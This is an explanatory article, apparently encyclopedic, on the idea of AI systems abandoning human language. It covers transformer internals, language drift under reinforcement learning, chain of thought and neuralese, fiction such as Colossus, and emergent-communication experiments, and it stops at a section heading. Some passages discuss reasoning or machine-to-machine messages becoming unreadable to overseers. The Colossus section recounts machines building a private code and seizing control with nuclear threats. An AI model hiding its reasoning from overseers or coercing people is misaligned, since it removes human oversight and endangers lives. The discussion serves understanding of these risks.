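# AI systems that abandon human language: the fictional scenario and language models trained on human text

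## The scenario and the parts of a language model it concerns

The machine-code scenario is the idea that AI systems will stop using human language and will think or communicate in a form that people cannot read. Its familiar version comes from science fiction such as *Colossus*, in which two military supercomputers begin to exchange messages that their builders cannot follow. Most AI systems now in wide use are language models, which are programs that learn to continue a piece of text by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Their input and output are ordinary words.

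The scenario bundles three claims:

- The machines stop using human language.
- The replacement is their own invention, which no person designed or taught them.
- People cannot translate it.

In fiction the three usually occur together, but each can hold without the others. Two banking computers that exchange records in a binary format don't use English, yet engineers designed the format and anyone with the specification can decode it. Encrypted traffic is unreadable without the key, though people invented the cipher. Two programs might develop a private code that a patient observer could work out in an afternoon. A machine could also keep producing English words but give them its own meanings, in which case the departure from human language would not be visible in the text.

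"Cannot translate" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that nobody has built the tools yet, or that the tools exist but are too slow and expensive for routine use. A much stronger reading is that the content has no counterpart in any human language, so even a perfect tool could not translate it.

### Literal machine code

Machine code in the literal sense is the set of numerically encoded instructions that a processor carries out directly, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to another instruction. Language models mostly run on graphics processors, chips that perform many such operations in parallel. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes tools that translate their machine code into a form programmers can read. The manual for these tools, *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026), prints a short program in both forms. For example, the number 0x0000000502097221 (the prefix "0x"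 marks base sixteen) is the first half of an instruction that the tools display as "FADD R9, R2, R5". This instruction adds the numbers in registers 2 and 5, which are small storage slots on the chip, and puts the sum in register 9. The register numbers 5, 2 and 9 appear as digits in the encoded number.

Few programmers work at this level. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0* describes an intermediate language, PTX, which software translates into the chip's own instructions when someone installs the program. PTX includes instructions to add, multiply, load and store numbers, and to multiply whole grids of them, which takes up most of a language model's running time. The public documentation is incomplete. Mesa, an open-source project for graphics drivers, notes in *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* that NVIDIA's manual briefly describes most of the hardware instructions.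 The gaps matter to people who write drivers but have no bearing on what a model has learned.

The same instructions that run a language model also render 3D scenes, simulate physical systems and run financial calculations. A full listing of the instructions a model executes would show billions of multiplications and additions. A reader could understand each one but could not tell from them whether the model was writing a recipe or a proof, because the difference is in the numbers being multiplied and added.

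Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, for example, presents a very small but complete language model, including its training, in 200 lines of the programming language Python. The model learns from a list of 32,000 first names and then produces new ones, such as "kamon", "vialan" and "keylen". The only lines of the program that concern names are those that fetch the list and print the results. Everything the model learns about names is stored in its parameters, 4,192 numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

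Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network to compiled software. The parameters correspond to the compiled program, the network's design to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. An activation is a list of numbers that a model computes at one layer while processing one token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers who study a network must work out what its activations represent, much as someone reverse-engineering ordinary software must work out what each part of memory represents without the programmer's variable names. In a network, however, no programmer chose the variables.

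### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. Before a model processes the unfinished sentence "She unlocked the door with her", software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. The tokenizer keeps a common word such as "the" as one token but splits rarer words, so "unlocked" might become "un" and "locked". Karpathy puts the vocabulary of a large model at roughly 100,000 tokens. Each token has an identification number whose size has no meaning.

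The model replaces each identification number with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned for that token during training. In large models the list has 10,000 entries or more. This vector is the first value of the residual stream, the running activation at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that at the first layer the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. At the position of "her", for example, the stream does not yet reflect the door or the unlocking.

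Each layer changes the stream in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions. The model computes a vector called a query from the stream at "her". It also computes two vectors, a key and a value, from that position and each earlier one, but never from later ones. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and sums the products to give each position a score. It then converts the scores into fractions that sum to one and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. If training has gone well, "locked" and "door" get large fractions here, and attention moves information about them to the position of "her". In the second step, a small network called a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately.

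Both steps add their result to the residual stream and leave the rest of it in place. The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum:

residual stream = the token's starting vector + the outputs of all earlier layers

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

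A large model has a hundred layers or more. By the last of them, the stream at "her" has become a vector from which the model can read off what should come next. It multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, which yields one score z for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. In this example (the figures are invented), "key" might get 0.7, "own" 0.06 and "keys" 0.05, with the rest spread thinly over the other tokens. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "key", it adds that token to the text and runs the model again on "She unlocked the door with her key" to find the next token. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end. A conversation with a chatbot works the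 same way, and the question and the reply form one growing sequence.

The model's input and output are words, and everything in between is vectors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly describes activations as the long lists of numbers that Claude turns words into before it produces words again. Researchers call a pattern in the activations a representation if it tracks something, such as the fact that the door was locked, and affects what the model does. A feature is a smaller unit, a single direction or component in the activations that responds to one kind of content.

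### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The parameters get their values in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of mostly human-written text. For each token, training computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "key" and the model gave it a probability of 0.7, the loss is about 0.36. If the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. An algorithm then works backwards through the network, finds whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Karpathy's model of names started with a loss of about 3.3, which is what random guessing among its 27 tokens gives, and reached about 2.37 after 1,000 such steps. Large models train on trillions of tokens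 of web pages, books and computer code.

A pretrained model continues documents. To make it answer questions, developers first train it further on selected conversations, with the same loss as before. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, and people, another model or an algorithm score them. Training makes the responses with high scores, or rewards, more probable. Karpathy points out that the model is still training on documents at this stage, but the tokens in them now come from the model itself.

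Pretraining holds a model to human language because any departure from human usage raises the loss directly. In reinforcement learning, the score may depend only on whether the answer is correct, in which case a correct response in odd or garbled wording scores as well as one in clear English. When training rewards success and not readability, a model can gradually depart from ordinary usage, which researchers call language drift.

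Developers often counter it with a KL penalty, a training cost for moving away from an earlier model's probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early paper to use one. The researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts which texts people will prefer, and then trained a language model to score well on it. The penalty kept the language model within the range of texts on which the reward model's scores were valid. In tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

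The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form. Training looks for the parameters that maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is the earlier model, which stays fixed. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β is a number that sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, programs often estimate the penalty one token at a time:

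penalty at token t ≈ β · [ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where y_<t means the part of the response already written. Suppose that both models give a token a probability of 0.5. The two logarithms cancel and the token costs nothing. Suppose instead that the model in training gives it 0.5 and the earlier model gave it 0.0005. The difference of the logarithms is about 6.9, and with β at 0.1 the token costs about 0.69. A hundred tokens of that kind would cost 69, far more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer could repay.

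The penalty protects readability indirectly, because the earlier model learned from human writing and gives garbled strings very low probabilities. The formula does not measure whether a person can read the text. A familiar word used in an unfamiliar sense would add little to the penalty if the word itself was likely at that point. The developer also chooses β, and setting it to zero removes the penalty.

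### Chain of thought

Much reinforcement learning now acts on the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. The forum post *What is neuralese?* compares it to a journal. The model writes down some intermediate thoughts, takes that text back in as input, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. The text is usually in English, though models sometimes reason in Chinese or in the user's language.

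Writing helps because of the model's architecture. In a standard transformer, the layers run once per token, in order from first to last. Attention lets a layer use what was computed at earlier positions, but only by the layers before it. Only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through text. Neuralese is a proposal to remove this requirement by using vectors of numbers instead of words.

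### Three places where human language could be lost

Fiction about AI systems abandoning human language is usually about the messages they send each other. When two language models divide up a task, they ordinarily communicate in text that a person can read in the log. They would abandon human language in these messages if they came to exchange strings or vectors that worked equally well for them but meant nothing to a person reading the log.

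Unlike its messages to other machines, a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is for its own use, so it can work even if no one else understands it. The wording of this reasoning could drift while the final answer and every message to other machines stayed in good English. A model could also reason in plain sentences but send other machines a compressed code.

The three claims apply differently to the activations. A model cannot stop using human language there, because the activations were vectors from the start. Training produced what the vectors stand for; no engineer designed it. The third claim, about whether people can translate them, remains open, and how one approaches it depends partly on how one defines a feature. One convenient definition is a meaningful property of the input that people can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction. Olah finds this unsatisfactory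 because it excludes features that humans do not understand. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representations can be divided, whether or not anyone has a word for them.

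## Machine languages in fiction from Colossus to Her

In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus* and Universal's 1970 film of it, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States hands control of its nuclear weapons to a computer called Colossus, which soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine called Guardian. Their conversation is a nearly complete example of the scenario in which AI systems abandon human language. Later writers gave their machines other reasons for abandoning it, but Richard Powers imagined a machine that learned from literature and kept using human language.

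### Colossus and Guardian

Fehlinger (2001) transcribed much of the film's dialogue in *Colossus and the Singularity*. Colossus announces "There is another system" and orders its staff to set up a link. Its designer, Charles Forbin, persuades the President to agree, arguing that the Americans will learn a lot about the Soviet machine. Colossus first sends the multiplication table. In Polster and Ross's transcript of the same scene, on the *Colossus* page of their collection on mathematics in films, one of the scientists guesses that Colossus is looking for common ground. The head of the CIA telephones to ask whether this is a joke.

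In less than an hour Colossus goes from multiplication to calculus, which the staff find sound but "different". Forbin asks a colleague to print what the machine is sending at that moment, and he can't follow it. He calls it "deep in finite absolutes", which is not a term in real mathematics. A colleague concludes that it is beyond any human's knowledge. Forbin disagrees, because "we can go back and analyze this whole printout in detail". He is right, at least for a while. After a few hours of study, his team has extracted a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of Eddington's theory of the expanding universe.

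Guardian meanwhile begins to answer. The two machines then develop an "intersystem language" that only they can understand, according to *Colossus*, a University of Southern California essay on the film.

People therefore lose track of the conversation twice, first because the mathematics becomes too advanced and arrives too fast, though patient readers can still work through it, and then because the machines change the code. In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, Pynadath (2007) gives an engineer's explanation of why the machines need a shared language. Colossus has a centralized design and Guardian a distributed one, and with no other language in common, they use mathematics as an interlingua, or shared intermediate language.

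The method resembles Lincos, a language that the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed for radio messages to other civilizations. *Android Linguistics* (Donahue, 2021), a dissertation on the place of language in AI research, explains that because the recipients may not know the code, the sender first transmits a long textbook that teaches it. Anyone who records the lessons gets the same instruction as the intended pupil. Forbin's staff have the printout from the multiplication table onwards, and Guardian learned from the same material. With enough time, the staff should be able to learn the intersystem language too, unless the machines later came to rely on something that never passed over the link. The characters don't pursue this because events move too quickly.

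The American and Soviet leaders cut the link. In the novel they fear that the computers will give away military secrets. In the film, according to Horrorthriller's review *Colossus*, they do it because people can no longer understand the conversation. Colossus demands the link back and fires a missile at the Soviet Union, and Guardian fires one at the United States. In the novel neither machine will shoot down the missiles until the leaders give in. The machines then destroy both in flight, but the explosions kill thousands of people. In the film Colossus intercepts the missile aimed at America, but its own missile destroys a Soviet oil complex and the town around it. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that the Soviets were trying to reconnect Guardian at the time but couldn't do it fast enough. The film ends with the two computers in charge as a single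 entity, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*.

Colossus never stops using English with people. It uses English to demand the link, and later to threaten, bargain and broadcast to the world. When Forbin undresses in front of its cameras and says he is as naked as the day he was born, it replies that he was not born with a watch. Sci-fi Interfaces found no scene in which it misunderstands a person or says anything hard to follow. In the terms of the previous section, people can still understand the messages addressed to them, but they can no longer follow the messages between machines, and they never had access to the machine's reasoning.

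It is less clear how Colossus became so capable. At its launch Forbin assures reporters that it cannot initiate new thought, but he later tells the President that it has a "heuristic programming section", which simulates human learning. Soon after the launch, a diagnostic test that should take more than 1,100 seconds finishes in 6.45, roughly 170 times faster. Fehlinger infers that Colossus has been rewriting its own software, because it cannot yet change its hardware. Colossus does learn, then, but through one component of a program that people wrote. Nothing suggests that it picked up its abilities, or its English, from reading.

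### Lem's unreadable literature

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took the idea much further in *Imaginary Magnitude* (1973), a collection of introductions to books that do not exist. One of them introduces *A History of Bitic Literature*, a five-volume scholarly work from 2009. Lem's fictional scholars define bitic literature as any work whose real author is not human. They divide it into a "cis-human" part, which still deals with human problems, and a "trans-human" part, which people understand poorly or not at all.

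Lem's early machines play with words. They take "horseman" to mean a centaur and "knee guard" to mean a dwarf sentinel, and they coin "wordiot" for someone who writes compulsively. The scholars explain that the machines' first reality is language, while for people it is the world. A computer at this stage can form words but cannot tell which combinations people would find silly. Colossus, by contrast, starts with arithmetic. The scholars' account also fits a system that has encountered the world only through text, though Lem's machines learned word formation by being taught its rules, not by reading a library.

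Nobody asks the machines to write the later works. The engineers find that their machines need periods of rest, during which they keep producing a kind of mumble that people at first call "machine dreams". Later the engineers let some machines write with no program, rules or limits, and those texts gradually lose their connection with human concerns. Lem's fictional scholars call the end of this process "apostasy", a departure from human norms for creating and explaining meaning. The machines stop writing for human readers once nothing requires them to, rather than to keep a secret or outwit a rival.

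People can still try to translate by setting some machines to interpret the works of others, but the number of components needed grows exponentially as the texts get harder. If each step in difficulty doubled that number, to take an invented rate, thirty steps would multiply it by about a billion. For the most extreme texts, people can't get even a vague idea of the content. Lem's scholars therefore take a position between two of the readings of "cannot translate" in the previous section. They leave open whether the content has a human counterpart, but say that the equipment needed to find out grows without limit, which in practice leaves people as helpless as if there were none. Cosmologists know that they will never exhaust the universe and don't complain, so the scholars wonder why people should mind failing to exhaust something they made themselves.

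By contrast, the machine in *Golem XIV*, which Lem began in the same volume and later expanded into a separate book, speaks human language fluently, but almost everything else about it is obscure. Golem is an American military supercomputer that loses interest in strategy and lectures to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead. In *Instructions*, a chapter written as a notice to first-time visitors, Lem warns that Golem thinks more than a million times faster than a person, so a speech it composes in seconds takes an hour to deliver. It has rebuilt itself several times, and its makers only partly understand its structure. It sometimes does not answer questions, or ends a session without explanation.

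Gauges in the conference room show how much power Golem is using, how much of the system is taking part in the discussion and how many other jobs it is running. According to the notice, visitors should not make too much of the readings, because they measure physical processes and not informational ones. A low reading doesn't indicate the quality of what Golem is saying. Like a listing of a processor's instructions, the readings are accurate but don't describe content.

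Golem does its own translating, and the audience cannot check what it leaves out. In *To Hear the Other*, Piekutowski reads the lectures as a sign that the machine needs to take part in language. That reading may be too warm. According to the notice for visitors, Golem has neither personality nor character in any sense they would recognize, and its sister machine, Honest Annie, does not bother to talk to people at all. Golem itself eventually falls silent, so even if it has some need for human language, it can apparently do without it.

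### Operating systems in Her

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore Twombly, who writes personal letters on behalf of strangers, falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a woman's voice. Samantha's greatest skill is language. She reads and corrects Theodore's letters, and later picks the best ones and sends them to a publisher.

Late in the film, Samantha introduces Theodore to Alan Watts, a British philosopher who died in 1973. A group of operating systems has built a new version of Watts from his writings and everything else known about him. Samantha and Watts explain that they have been having dozens of conversations at once, involving new feelings for which no words exist. Samantha then asks whether Theodore would mind if she and Watts continued "post-verbally". He says he doesn't mind, and neither he nor the audience hears the rest of the conversation.

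As in *Colossus*, the machines drop human language only among themselves, and Samantha still talks to Theodore in English. Their reasons are new. Human language lacks words they need, and it is too slow for Samantha, who by this stage is talking to thousands of other people and systems while she talks to Theodore. She later compares their relationship to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words have become almost infinite. In the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, imaginary AI systems take a similar step for a more technical reason, which is that vectors carry more information than words.

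It is harder to tell in *Her* than in the earlier works whether translation is possible. Samantha says that the place she is going is hard to explain, which sounds like the strongest claim, that the content has no counterpart in human language. But her comparison with the book is a partial translation, and Theodore seems to understand some of it. People also use comparisons to describe pain or music to each other. The film never explains what post-verbal communication consists of, so the claim can't be tested further.

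### A network that reads novels

The narrator of Richard Powers's 1995 novel *Galatea 2.2* is a novelist also called Richard Powers. He and a cognitive scientist named Philip Lentz bet that they can build a neural network that does as well as a human student on a master's examination in English literature. They go through versions A to H. Powers reads aloud to them, beginning with simple sentences and moving on to poems and novels. He names the last version Helen.

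Helen has no native code to go back to. Her abilities come from adjustments to her network's connections as she takes in human sentences, and English is the only language in which she can do anything that matters to the bet. She has a serious problem with language, but it is almost the reverse of the machine-code scenario, since she knows a great many words for things she has never seen or touched. When Powers gives her news reports to fill in what literature left out, she reads about a brutal assault and stops cooperating. She comes back for the examination, where the passage is Caliban's speech in *The Tempest* about an island full of noises. She answers in a few plain sentences that people are the ones who can hear such airs and that she never felt at home here, then shuts herself down.

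So Helen abandons human language only by falling silent, and nothing she says needs translating. The inner workings of the network remain hidden. Lentz proposes to damage selected parts of Helen and see which abilities disappear, much as neurologists have learned about the brain from patients with injuries. Powers is horrified and argues against it. Lentz's proposal is the only serious plan in these works to find out how a machine thinks by examining it, and researchers do use this method on neural networks.

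### Programs, mathematics and English as an interface

*Colossus* assumes that people program the machine's abilities into it, that it works most naturally in mathematics, and that human language is an interface added for its users. If all three assumptions hold, two such machines have no reason to use English with each other, so it is hardly surprising that they use a machine language instead.

The other works keep some of these assumptions and drop others. Golem descends from a line of programmed military computers, and its speech is plainly an interface. Samantha tells Theodore that her character comes from the programmers who wrote her, although she grows through experience, and mathematics plays no part in her story. Lem's bitic authors begin with words. The assumption that speech is an interface lasts longest. All the advanced machines except Helen have a richer inner life behind their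 words, which they use as a courtesy to people.

This was a reasonable picture of AI for its time. Donahue dates search-based systems to the 1950s and 1960s, knowledge-based systems to the 1970s and 1980s, and data-driven systems to the 1990s and after. Neural networks existed throughout, but in the first two periods researchers usually gave a computer knowledge by writing it down in a formal notation. John McCarthy, who helped popularize the term "artificial intelligence", spent much of his career looking for the right notation. In his part of the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which helped found the field, he planned an artificial language formal enough for programming a computer and close enough to English for people to use.

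Two years later McCarthy described a program called Advice Taker, which would take in facts as sentences and reason from them. In his example, the program is given the facts that the user is at a desk, the desk is at home and the car is at home, and it deduces that the user should walk to the car and drive to the airport. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to the word "at". If being at the desk puts a person at the house, then the house is also at the nearest stretch of road, which is at the next stretch, and so on until the person is at the airport without having moved. McCarthy replied that he had not meant to formalize the English word in this way, though Donahue finds it unclear what else he could have meant.

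In the 1970s McCarthy also proposed a Common Business Communication Language, which the computers of different companies would use to exchange orders and negotiate prices. He expected to finish the design quickly, but as Donahue recounts, a language that could express every possible purchase order or negotiation turned out to need essentially all the machinery of a human language. This counts against the way *Colossus* treats mathematics. A formal code is ideal for calculus, but two governments' defence computers would also have to discuss treaties, intentions and how particular generals are likely to react under pressure. If McCarthy's experience is any guide, an intersystem language that could do this would have much of the structure of English, whatever its symbols looked like.

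The last of these projects was Elephant 2000, a programming language that McCarthy (1990) proposed for programs that deal with people or with other organizations' programs. Its inputs and outputs are speech acts, a term from philosophy for things people do by saying something, such as asking, offering or promising. An airline's program might promise a passenger a seat. To be correct, the program must, among other things, keep its promises and answer questions truthfully. The name comes from the saying that an elephant never forgets. A program can refer directly to past events, so a passenger has a reservation if he made one and has not cancelled it. McCarthy never completed or implemented the language.

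Elephant 2000 is a machine language in that machines would use it with each other, but it has almost nothing else in common with the intersystem language of *Colossus*. People would write it, publish it and hold the machines' owners to what was said in it. McCarthy also had doubts about English as an interface. He complained that programmers who added English to a finished program had already decided what could be said, which he considered the hard part. By his standard, the film leaves Colossus's English unexplained. Someone must have worked out how to represent watches, birthdays and jokes inside a defence computer, but no one in the film mentions having done it.

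Another reason to be careful with fiction as evidence for untranslatable languages is that novelists have to write in a human one. Donahue discusses this in connection with China Miéville's *Embassytown* (2011), whose aliens cannot separate words from the things they stand for. When the aliens speak in the book, they sound much like everyone else. Jones, Lem and Jonze avoid the problem by not showing the language. The audience instead gets a scientist's reaction to a printout, a scholar's introduction or silence. In each case a character reports that people cannot understand the machines, and the audience has no way to check.

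### Underwood and the Library of Babel

*Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning* (Underwood, 2021) argues that stories of this kind gave people the wrong idea of what was coming. Ted Underwood, a professor of information sciences and English, wrote it shortly after the release of GPT-3, an early large language model. He says news reports about machine learning lead readers to picture a robot, either a helpful servant or an inscrutable enemy like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But a model such as GPT-3 has no desires or plans. It has learned patterns of association among symbols, and when it writes a sentence, it selects one from the vast range of sentences that its training data imply. Someone had used it, for example, to produce what the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome might have written about Twitter. Underwood prefers to compare the model to the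 Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, which Underwood describes as an extrapolation of human culture.

Colossus starts outside human culture and communicates with people through a terminal. None of the films prepares viewers for a system like a language model, which starts with human writing and whose ability to use English is not a separate part that someone could remove.

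The complaint goes too far as a claim about science fiction in general. Twenty-six years earlier, Powers had imagined a network that learns from literature. Lem came closer still in 1973, in another part of the introduction to bitic literature, where a group of computers translates the works of Dostoevsky into English and then, during a rest period, writes a new Dostoevsky novel in Russian. The scholars explain that the machines had laid out the meaning of the existing works in an abstract space, found that they formed a ring with a gap in it, and written the book that belonged in the gap. This is very nearly what Underwood means by exploring a space of possible texts, and the Alan Watts of *Her* is another example. It would be fairer to say that the famous stories did not prepare people and that fewer people read the apt ones.

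Beguš (2025) argues in *Artificial Humanities* that stories about humanlike machines steered the development of language technologies, even where the stories were far removed from the technology. The book's central example is the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his own statue. There is some support for this argument in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which he named ELIZA after the heroine of Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*. Beguš concludes that designers should think of AI as a fundamentally nonhuman agent. For secret machine languages, the influence of fiction is easier to find in how people describe AI than in how they build it. In 2017, for example, newspapers compared chatbot experiments to films.

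Underwood's argument is partly out of date. He thought autonomous AI might be a few decades away, but within five years developers were using reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It is therefore no longer complete to describe the models only as maps of culture.

The comparison with Borges also has an implication for language drift that Underwood does not draw. In the story, each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line, and the alphabet has 25 symbols. That allows 25 to the power of 1,312,000 different books, nearly all of them gibberish. Pretraining steers a model towards the tiny fraction that resembles human writing. The model could still produce the others, however, and language drift could take it towards books that look like noise to people but are still useful to the model.

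## Experiments in which agents invented their own codes, from the 1990s to 2019

Since the 1990s, researchers have built programs that invent their own codes, as the fictional Colossus and Guardian do. They give two or more programs, called agents, a task in which one agent needs information that only another can see. They supply symbols with no assigned meaning and reward the agents for success. The signalling system that develops is called emergent communication. Nobody designs these codes, so the experiments support the claim that machines can invent a replacement for human language. They don't show machines abandoning human language, because the agents began with none. Whether people could translate the codes depended largely on how the researchers set up the task.

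### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in his 1969 book *Convention*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conventions are "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the rest of the world fixes them. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) sets out the usual rules. A speaker sees an object and sends a symbol to a listener, who sees only the symbol and chooses an object. Both earn a reward only if the listener chooses the object the speaker saw.

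Suppose there are four equally likely objects (a cup, a key, a shoe and a lamp) and four symbols, A to D. The speaker can pair objects with symbols in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways. In 24 of them (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), every object has its own symbol, and a listener who knows the code is right every time. If all four objects share one symbol, the listener has to guess and is right a quarter of the time. With the best possible listener,

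average reward = number of different symbols in use / 4

So 24 codes tie for first place. If we replace the four letters with the words "cup", "key", "shoe" and "lamp", only one of the 24 codes uses the words as English speakers do, and a code in which "shoe" means the key earns as much. With ten objects and ten words, the English code is one of 3,628,800 that tie.

Chance successes early on determine which code the agents end up with. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the learning process using urns. The speaker has an urn for each object, containing balls marked with symbols, and the listener has an urn for each symbol, containing balls marked with objects. The speaker draws a symbol from the object's urn, and the listener draws an object from that symbol's urn. After a success, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. If the speaker's urn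 for the cup starts with one ball for each of four symbols, a single success with A raises the chance of drawing A next time from 1 in 4 to 2 in 5. The agents can also get stuck with an imperfect code. If A stands for both the cup and the key, B for the shoe, and C and D both for the lamp, they succeed three times in four, and neither agent can do better by changing its behavior alone.

### Talking Heads

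Agreeing on a code is harder in a population, because each agent needs one that works with everyone it meets. *Lexical Consensus* (2026), a study of word learning in artificial agents, traces research on this problem from Lewis through the language games of the computer scientist Luc Steels to the neural networks of the 2010s.

Steels's Talking Heads experiment opened at an exhibition in Antwerp in 1999, with further sites in Brussels and Paris. Each "head" was a camera aimed at a whiteboard with geometric shapes on it, and agents travelled over the internet from one camera to another (Steels, 2015, *The Talking Heads experiment*). The speaker picked a shape, found a property that set it apart from the others, and produced its word for that property. If it had no word, it made one up from random syllables. The listener guessed which shape the speaker meant and pointed its camera at it. If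 the guess was wrong, the speaker pointed at the right shape, and the listener inferred a possible meaning for the word.

The agents started with neither concepts nor words. They built concepts by dividing a scale, such as redness or horizontal position, into smaller and smaller ranges, and some of the resulting concepts had no English equivalent. In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues give the example of "malewina", which might mean that something is high up, at the extreme left and not very red. Each agent kept a score for every pairing of a word with a meaning. After a successful game, both agents raised the score of the pairing they had used and lowered the scores of competing pairings, so successful words spread.

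In four months, just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games and created 8,000 words for 500 concepts. About 100 words formed a core vocabulary, and eight of these accounted for about 80 per cent of use, including "wogglesplat" for left, "gorewa" for top and "kazozo" for green. The agents generally succeeded in 70 to 80 per cent of games.

The code depended on pointing. When a camera moved and its aim was off, the false feedback destroyed the vocabulary the agents had built up. In a separate simulation with 20 agents, no shared vocabulary formed while pointing was very unreliable, but once one had formed, it survived when pointing became that unreliable again.

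Members of the public could teach words to the agents. Three days after the launch, Steels wrote to colleagues that "green" apparently meant red and that he was teaching his agents "rouge" instead. "Rouge" became the dominant word for red. Each agent stored its words in a list with their meanings, so people could translate the invented language by looking inside the agents. The researchers could also plot changes in meaning, such as how "bozopite" wavered between "large" and "wide" before settling on "large" once enough tall, narrow shapes had appeared to separate the two.

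### Photographs and question games

Neural networks store no list of what their symbols mean, so researchers have to compare the symbols with the situations in which a network sends them. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) did this in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, using photographs of 463 kinds of object, from cats to cars. One network, the sender, received two photographs, one marked as the target, and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Another, the receiver, got the same two photographs in random order and had to pick the target. After 10,000 games, it picked correctly almost every time.

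One type of sender used as many as 58 symbols. A simpler type used only two and still succeeded in 99 per cent of games, which is possible because the receiver only has to choose between two pictures. The researchers found that the two symbols corresponded roughly to living and non-living things, but that distinction can't be the whole code, because it doesn't help when both pictures show animals. If half the objects were living, a code based only on that distinction would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. The symbols must also have carried some comparison between the pictures that the researchers did not identify.

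To measure how closely the symbols matched human categories, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They then calculated the percentage of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group, such as mammals or weapons. The best result was 46 per cent, against about 19 per cent for symbols assigned at random. Even this result was not due to the game alone, because the agents received the output of a vision network that had already learned to sort pictures into 1,000 human categories, rather than raw photographs.

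Teaching the sender human words made a larger difference. When it alternated between playing the game and learning the English names of 100 kinds of object, the figure rose to 70 per cent. The researchers then gave the agents new pictures, most of which showed none of those objects, and showed people the sender's word. People picked the right picture 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All ten participants took "dolphin" to refer to a stretch of sea. The game gave the sender a reason to communicate, but it learned from examples of human naming to do so in words people could understand.

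Other teams were reporting at about this time that codes people could interpret had emerged without such help. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, examined when this happens. Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, without seeing it. They have two rounds of question and answer, and each question or answer is a single symbol. The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

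The researchers first gave each agent 64 symbols. The agents soon made no errors on the training objects, but the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. The questioner identified the object from the code and reported the attributes it needed. For objects outside the training set, the agents had no agreed codes, and they got both attributes right only 25.6 per cent of the time.

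The researchers then allowed three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, matching the three attributes and twelve values, which seems ideal for a humanlike code. The agents instead used the questioner's first symbol to convey the whole task and the answerer's two symbols jointly to pick out a pair of values, so the second symbol meant nothing without the first. The researchers found this language very hard to interpret. The agents' success rate on new objects was 38.5 per cent.

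A readable code appeared only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Without memory, it could no longer spread one message over two answers. The questioner now used X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answer "1" always meant blue when it followed X. Success on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent.

This last code is compositional, which means that the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. A translator needs only fifteen dictionary entries, for three questions and twelve answers, to read any conversation in it, including conversations about objects that nobody has seen before. A dictionary of the serial-number code needs at least one entry for each object and does not help with new ones. A patient person could compile it for 64 objects, but doing so for millions would be impractical, even though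 no single entry would be hard to understand.

### Long messages for common inputs

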